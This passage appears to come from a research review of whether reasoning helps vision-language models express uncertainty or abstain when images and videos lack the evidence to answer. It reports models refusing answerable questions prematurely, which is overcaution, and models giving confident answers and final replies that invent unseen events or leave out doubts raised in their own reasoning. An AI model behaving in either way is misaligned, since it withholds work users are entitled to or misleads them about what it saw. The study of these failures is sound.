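| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.1% | 69.6% | 88.4% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 70.3% | 58.8% | 85.2% |

Recovery also reached 87% and 83% when the false sentence began with "Looking at the image", a wording absent from the training examples. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't teach models to check their reasoning against the image, but that they can learn to do so. However, the new questions came from the same three sources as the training questions, and the planted error was always in the first sentence. Errors that a model makes itself, later in its reasoning and in its own words, may be harder to catch.

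### From unchecked reasoning to confidence

There is some evidence that models are less confident when they describe objects that are not in the image. In *Reasoning Within the Mind* (December 2025), Liu, Yang and colleagues compared reasoning steps that named an absent object with steps that did not. The steps that named absent objects had lower internal confidence and a weaker connection to the image.

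They also measured how far each token $x_t$ depended on the picture, by comparing its probability with the real image $I$ and with an altered copy $\tilde{I}$:

$$S_t = \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, I, q) - \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \tilde{I}, q).$$

A token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 scores 1.10, and one that doesn't depend on the image scores 0. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only a small share of tokens had high scores, and traces that depended more on the image were more often right. Long stretches of reasoning that barely refer to the image are therefore normal, and need not signal failure as long as the few tokens that report observations are accurate.

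This uncertainty may not last until the answer. Once a model has written "blue", even hesitantly, the word is fixed in the text, and the model can take it as given in later steps. That would fit Singal's finding that entropy in the trace was a better guide than entropy in the answer. Reinforcement learning may add to the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that it progressively lowered the entropy of models' answers. But in models they had also trained on misleading examples, answer entropy stayed comparatively high when the trace was wrong, so the answer distribution still partly reflected the conflict.

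None of these results measure stated confidence. Lyu and colleagues recorded answer probabilities only for replies without a false sentence, and neither they nor Shi and colleagues asked a misled model how sure it was. Yang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They found that stated confidence often changed little when they replaced the description of the picture in a trace, though the replacements were meant to be accurate. If confidence responds just as little to a wrong description, an unchecked misreading will lower accuracy and leave stated confidence about the same. The model would then be overconfident because its confidence hadn't fallen, which wouldn't show that reasoning had raised it. The swapped and planted images were also clear enough for the models to answer correctly without interference. No one has repeated these tests on blurred or dark pictures and asked for a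 confidence score each time.

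## Whether reasoning helps a model hold back when the image cannot settle the answer

If the answer isn't in an image, rechecking the image doesn't help, and the model should abstain. Reasoning could help it notice that information is missing, but could also lead it to invent that information. Training to reason seems to have made text-only models worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Reasoning fine-tuning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where developers explicitly train models to reason.

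### Matched videos with and without the answer

The most thorough visual test is *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026), which contains 1,404 pairs of video questions built with a physics simulator. Each pair has one answerable and one unanswerable version. In 202 pairs, a wall or similar obstacle hides the event in question, such as which of two balls leaves a tunnel first. In 500, the video stops before a chaotic process finishes, for example while dice are still tumbling. The other 702 pairs keep the complete video but ask a faulty question, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

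Three language models judged by majority vote whether each reply abstained. A reply that hedged but still named an outcome counted as an answer. The researchers then computed a score for each model:

$$\text{PECS} = \text{Acc} \times \max(0,\ \text{AbsRec} - \text{FalseAbs}).$$

Acc is accuracy on the answerable versions, AbsRec is the share of unanswerable versions the model abstains on, and FalseAbs is the share of answerable versions it abstains on. A model that is right on 70% of the answerable versions, and abstains on 50% of the unanswerable ones and 5% of the answerable ones, scores 0.70 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.315. A model that always abstains scores zero because its Acc is zero, and one that never abstains scores zero because its AbsRec and FalseAbs are both zero.

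The standard prompt told each model that it was part of a robot, that accuracy and efficiency were critical, and that it should not "think in circles". It didn't mention abstention. Under this prompt, the best of the 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292 and abstained on 49% of the unanswerable versions. GPT-5 at medium effort abstained on 9%.

A second prompt also told the model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient. GPT-5's abstention rate rose to 57%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 30% to 83%. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low reasoning budget had the best score, 0.568. False abstention stayed below 6% in the larger models, so they weren't simply abstaining more on every question. The small Gemma 4 E4B was less selective, with false abstention rising from 3% to 26%.

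The matched answerable versions matter because a higher refusal rate is hard to interpret on its own. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three small models questions that the accompanying images could not answer. An instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. But an instruction to refuse whatever "should not be answered", with no mention of evidence, raised them by 18 to 41 points. A model can evidently become more willing to refuse without getting better at recognising what is missing.

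Models also abstained more often when the gap in the evidence was more obvious. In an earlier version of TRAPSBench, they abstained 27% of the time under the standard prompt in the three scenarios where an object visibly hid the action, but only 5% in the other twelve blocked scenarios. When a video of tumbling dice showed the result, models named the right colour 26% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among six colours. They still abstained on only 6% of the versions that stopped early.

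### Thinking on and off

The table shows how often models abstained on unanswerable videos when the evidence was missing. "Permission" refers to the added sentence about saying "I don't know". The two approximate figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Blocked | Cut short | Blocked, with permission | Cut short, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 14.4% | 39.1% | 37.3% | 76.1% |
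| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 44.1% | 42.7% | 75.7% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, instruct version | 13.5% | 11.6% | about 54% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking version | 9.9% | 1.8% | about 70% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 3.8% | 1.7% | 69.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 2.0% | 6.1% | 72.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 1.3% | 6.4% | 74.4% | 43.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did clearly better with thinking on videos where the view was blocked. In one seesaw example, the model without thinking described a ball rolling into the blue bin, while the thinking version pointed out that no ball was visible. On videos that stopped early, the gain from thinking was only about four points.

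Qwen3-VL shows the opposite effect under the standard prompt. Its thinking version abstained less than the instruct version on both kinds of video and did worse on faulty questions, scoring 71.7% against 82.3% in one set and 32.3% against 44.9% in the other. When the prompt permitted abstaining, though, the thinking version abstained more on both kinds of video. Some of that was excess caution, since its false abstention was about three points higher, but the increase on blocked videos was much larger.

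GPT-5's abstention rate showed no steady trend as reasoning effort increased. Between no reasoning and high effort, it fell slightly on blocked videos and rose slightly on videos cut short. When the prompt permitted abstaining, the rate rose on blocked videos and fell by a large amount on videos cut short. GPT-5 Pro abstained more than the others under the standard prompt (10.7% and 12.4%), but it is a separate product. Cutting Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget barely changed its overall score (0.199 and 0.197).

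Pramono and colleagues base their discussion of reasoning on the earlier version of the benchmark, which contained duplicate videos and some questions that didn't match their clips. In that version, thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention on blocked videos from 4.9% to 15.1%. The two Qwen models were close on the visual cases. The thinking version abstained on 12.0% of blocked videos and 12.1% of those cut short, compared with 14.1% and 12.9% for the instruct version. The corrected benchmark shows differences in the same directions, but they are larger. The correction could explain this, but the companies may also have changed their models between the two rounds of testing.

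These comparisons don't isolate reasoning completely. The shared prompt called for a brief analysis before the answer, so even the models with thinking off did some reasoning in their visible reply. The two Qwen versions also differ in training. The Gemini comparison isolates reasoning better because it uses the same model with thinking on and off.

### Doubt that does not reach the answer

To find out why models failed to abstain, Pramono and colleagues sampled about 100 failures from each of six models. In 87% to 99% of these failures, the reply described something the video didn't show. One model reported that an object hit a wall 3.2 seconds into the video and bounced back, although the whole movement was out of sight.

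In the thinking models, 17% to 24% of the reasoning traces behind these failures expressed doubts about the evidence, but the final answers left those doubts out. The share was 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 24% for Qwen. Because thinking made Gemini abstain more often and Qwen less often, the researchers conclude that Gemini's doubts lead it to abstain, while Qwen answers despite them.

The sample can't establish that, because it contains only failures. To measure how often doubt leads to abstention, we would also need the traces that ended in abstention. In the earlier evaluation that supplied the sample, the two thinking models abstained at similar average rates across the four sets of questions (32% for Gemini and 29% for Qwen). The families differed more with thinking off (24% for Gemini and 36% for Qwen). The two thinking models may therefore act on doubt about equally often.

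A model's final answer sometimes differs from the reasoning before it. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, the reasoning of one medical model, Lingshu-7B, pointed to the right category for 57.6% of mammograms, but its stated answer was right for only 10.3%. MedGemma's answers were right more often than its reasoning (36.8% against 20.9%). Yang and colleagues found that hesitation in a reasoning trace often leaves the stated confidence unchanged.

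Pramono and colleagues then looked for signs of missing evidence in the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained a simple classifier to tell answerable from unanswerable versions in one set of questions and tested it on another. Its AUROC was as high as 0.91, though one combination of sets gave only 0.57. When they used only cases in which the model had failed to abstain, the AUROC still averaged 0.72 to 0.82, depending on the kind of transfer. These figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from whichever layer did best on the test questions.

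The researchers also tested whether this internal signal affects behaviour. They computed the average difference in the model's activity between unanswerable and answerable versions, then added it while the model answered questions it had enough evidence for. When the prompt gave permission to say "I don't know", false abstention rose from 11% to 54%. Under the standard prompt, it rose only from 0% to 1%. When they subtracted the same difference on unanswerable versions, again with permission to say "I don't know", abstention fell from 67% to 32%.

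This is good evidence that something in the model's activity can cause abstention, and that the standard prompt largely blocks that effect in this model. In LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, the same intervention worked without permission to abstain, raising false abstention from 13% to 50%. Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that the added signal could partly reflect a general tendency to hedge. Also, on the corrected benchmark, permission raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score only from 0.142 to 0.155, when a larger gain would be expected if the prompt were the main obstacle.

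They didn't measure whether a reasoning trace strengthens or weakens the signal. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that text-only models trained to reason registered internally whether a problem was solvable but still failed to abstain. Reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily lead a model to use this information in its answer.

### Reward design as an explanation

Pramono and colleagues suggest that model families differ because of what their training rewards. If developers reward fluent, committed reasoning and don't penalise speculation, models will learn to answer whatever the evidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. For a model with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is

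$$p - \lambda(1 - p),$$

which is positive when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With no penalty, even a blind guess is better than abstaining. With $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. For a blind guess among six die colours, any penalty above 0.2 makes abstaining the better choice.

The explanation is plausible but untested. Pramono and colleagues didn't train models with different rewards or compare the rewards that developers used. The explanation does fit one of the Qwen results, that the thinking version abstained readily once the prompt allowed it. Training may have changed the model's default behaviour more than its ability to recognise when an image cannot settle the answer.

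A small training experiment shows that reasoning can help when it leads to a refusal. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes an image-editing model that learned from examples to refuse impossible requests. When those examples included reasoning, the model refused 93.0% of impossible requests and completed 74.3% of possible ones. When generic refusals replaced the reasoning, the figures fell to 80.1% and 66.3%. The difference was largest for mazes, where the model has to work out whether a request is possible, and refusals fell from 96.0% to 41.3%. Each version was trained only once, and this experiment didn't vary the reward either.

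### Saying that the evidence is insufficient

A model can also answer while stating that it lacks information. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested this by withholding one of two inputs. In one task, a model had to name a film's genres from the poster without the plot summary, or from the summary without the poster. Other tasks paired equivalent representations, such as a formula and its graph, or two sets of camera views from a car. The model answered, predicted what it would answer if given the missing input, and stated whether its evidence was sufficient. The researchers then supplied the missing input to see whether the answer changed.

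Across ten models with thinking off, supplying the missing input typically changed the answer for 70.1% of films, but the models predicted a change for only 9.6%. They rarely called their evidence insufficient. On the films, they did so in only 13.9% of the cases where the answer later changed. The 70.1% is partly due to a strict rule that counts adding or dropping one genre as a change. Under a looser rule, the figure for the open models was still 62.9%.

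Javadov and colleagues repeated the test with thinking on, but report results for only two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. The small Qwen models lost up to 99% of their replies to loops and length limits. The table shows medians across all tasks for the two Gemma models.

| Measure | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Said the evidence was insufficient | 3.7% | 8.4% |
| Answer changed when the model had said so (precision) | 75.8% | 73.6% |
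| Model had said so when the answer changed (recall) | 5.7% | 9.4% |

Thinking made the models report insufficient evidence about twice as often, but those reports were no more precise. Nearly all of the increase came from films for which the models had only the poster. For those films, the rate rose from 5.9% to 56.7% in E2B and from 15.2% to 39.3% in E4B. When the models had only the plot summary, the rate stayed below 9%.

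Javadov and colleagues see the increase as a partial recovery of a real signal, since precision on the posters remained high, at 94.6% and 85.8%. But with thinking on, the plot summary changed 92.5% of E2B's answers and 83.6% of E4B's, so claims of insufficient evidence made at random would have been almost as precise. Thinking seems to have helped the models notice that posters are weak evidence in general, but there is little sign that it helped them tell which posters were sufficient.

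### Abstention in other recent tests

Other visual tests give little evidence that reasoning reliably leads models to abstain. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) covered the critical part of each image with a mosaic. Reasoning models' traces then contained more reflection on both the image and their own argument, but the models still had limited ability to abstain. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) asked spatial questions about partly hidden scenes, and no model scored above 55% on both the precision and the recall of its abstentions.

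*HalluWorld* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with extended thinking on and off, checking their answers against a simulated world whose true state was known. Thinking made almost no difference on questions that tested uncertainty. It reduced simple errors of observation, from 2.8% to 1.1% in Sonnet and from 3.7% to 1.7% in Opus, but increased false claims about causes and consequences, from 19.7% to 24.0% in Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% in Opus. *HalluWorld* attributes this increase to longer reasoning about what would happen next, which gives a model more chances to invent intermediate steps.

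Late-2026 models can be much better at abstaining than earlier models. In *EarthRecord* (November 2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues asked AI agents to answer questions about landscape changes from decades of satellite images. "Insufficient evidence" was always an option and was correct for 12 of the 238 questions. Over three runs of those 12, GPT-6 Astra chose it all 36 times and Claude Opus 5.5 chose it 35 times, but the older Gemini 3 Flash chose it only 5 times.

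Some of the models that were best at abstaining also abstained too early on answerable questions. GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models answered "insufficient evidence" in 46% to 67% of runs on answerable questions that required mapping what was on the ground, such as forest loss. They usually did so after two or three steps and without viewing an image. When they did answer these questions, they were right 85% to 98% of the time.

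The agents also gave a confidence with every answer, and it separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 for Opus 5.5 and 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra. But Zhang and colleagues don't compare the same model with and without reasoning. Their task also differs from recognising that a single picture is ambiguous. The evidence was insufficient because too few clear images existed for the period in question, which an agent can discover by counting files and cloud-free pixels.

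### The missing direct test

Abstention rates can't substitute for stated confidence because they depend both on how uncertain a model is and on how much certainty it needs before it will answer. Giving GPT-5 at medium effort permission to abstain raised its abstention rate on the same blocked videos from 2% to 73%. Reasoning could also lower a model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing its abstention rate, if the model abstains only when its confidence is below 0.5.

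A direct test would run the same model with and without reasoning on images whose ambiguity the researchers control, and record its stated confidence. No published study appears to have done this. Ferdous varied only the images. Welch and colleagues varied only the reasoning, and their prompt ruled out abstention by telling models that exactly one option was correct. Javadov and colleagues withheld whole inputs and left partly damaged ones to future work.

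Research on truly ambiguous images has focused on which reading a model reports. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested models from the LLaVA family on the duck-rabbit drawing and on synthetic images with two readings. The models mostly gave a single reading, though cues in the image or text could change which one. A model that answers "duck" may still have low confidence in that answer, so the result doesn't show overconfidence.

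Medical studies record stated confidence more often, and they confirm that it can be high without good evidence. *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) tested six models on 4,032 brain scans and 70 control images that showed noise or something other than a brain. Average confidence in wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 across the models. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, models that examined masked images of breast tissue were right about half the time, no better than chance. Their confidence averaged 67.6 out of 100 and was almost the same for right and wrong answers. In the mammography study, InternVL3-8B's confidence rose from 18.5 to 57.6 when it had no usable image.

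Two medical studies come closer to testing the effect of reasoning. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, collected stated confidence on 94 ultrasound cases from three reasoning models and from GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. Any difference in confidence could come from other differences between the models. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) measured agreement between sampled answers with and without a chain of thought, and collected stated confidence with several separate prompts. A direct test could start from that design and show each medical image at several levels of blur or noise, including one at which even a specialist could not answer.
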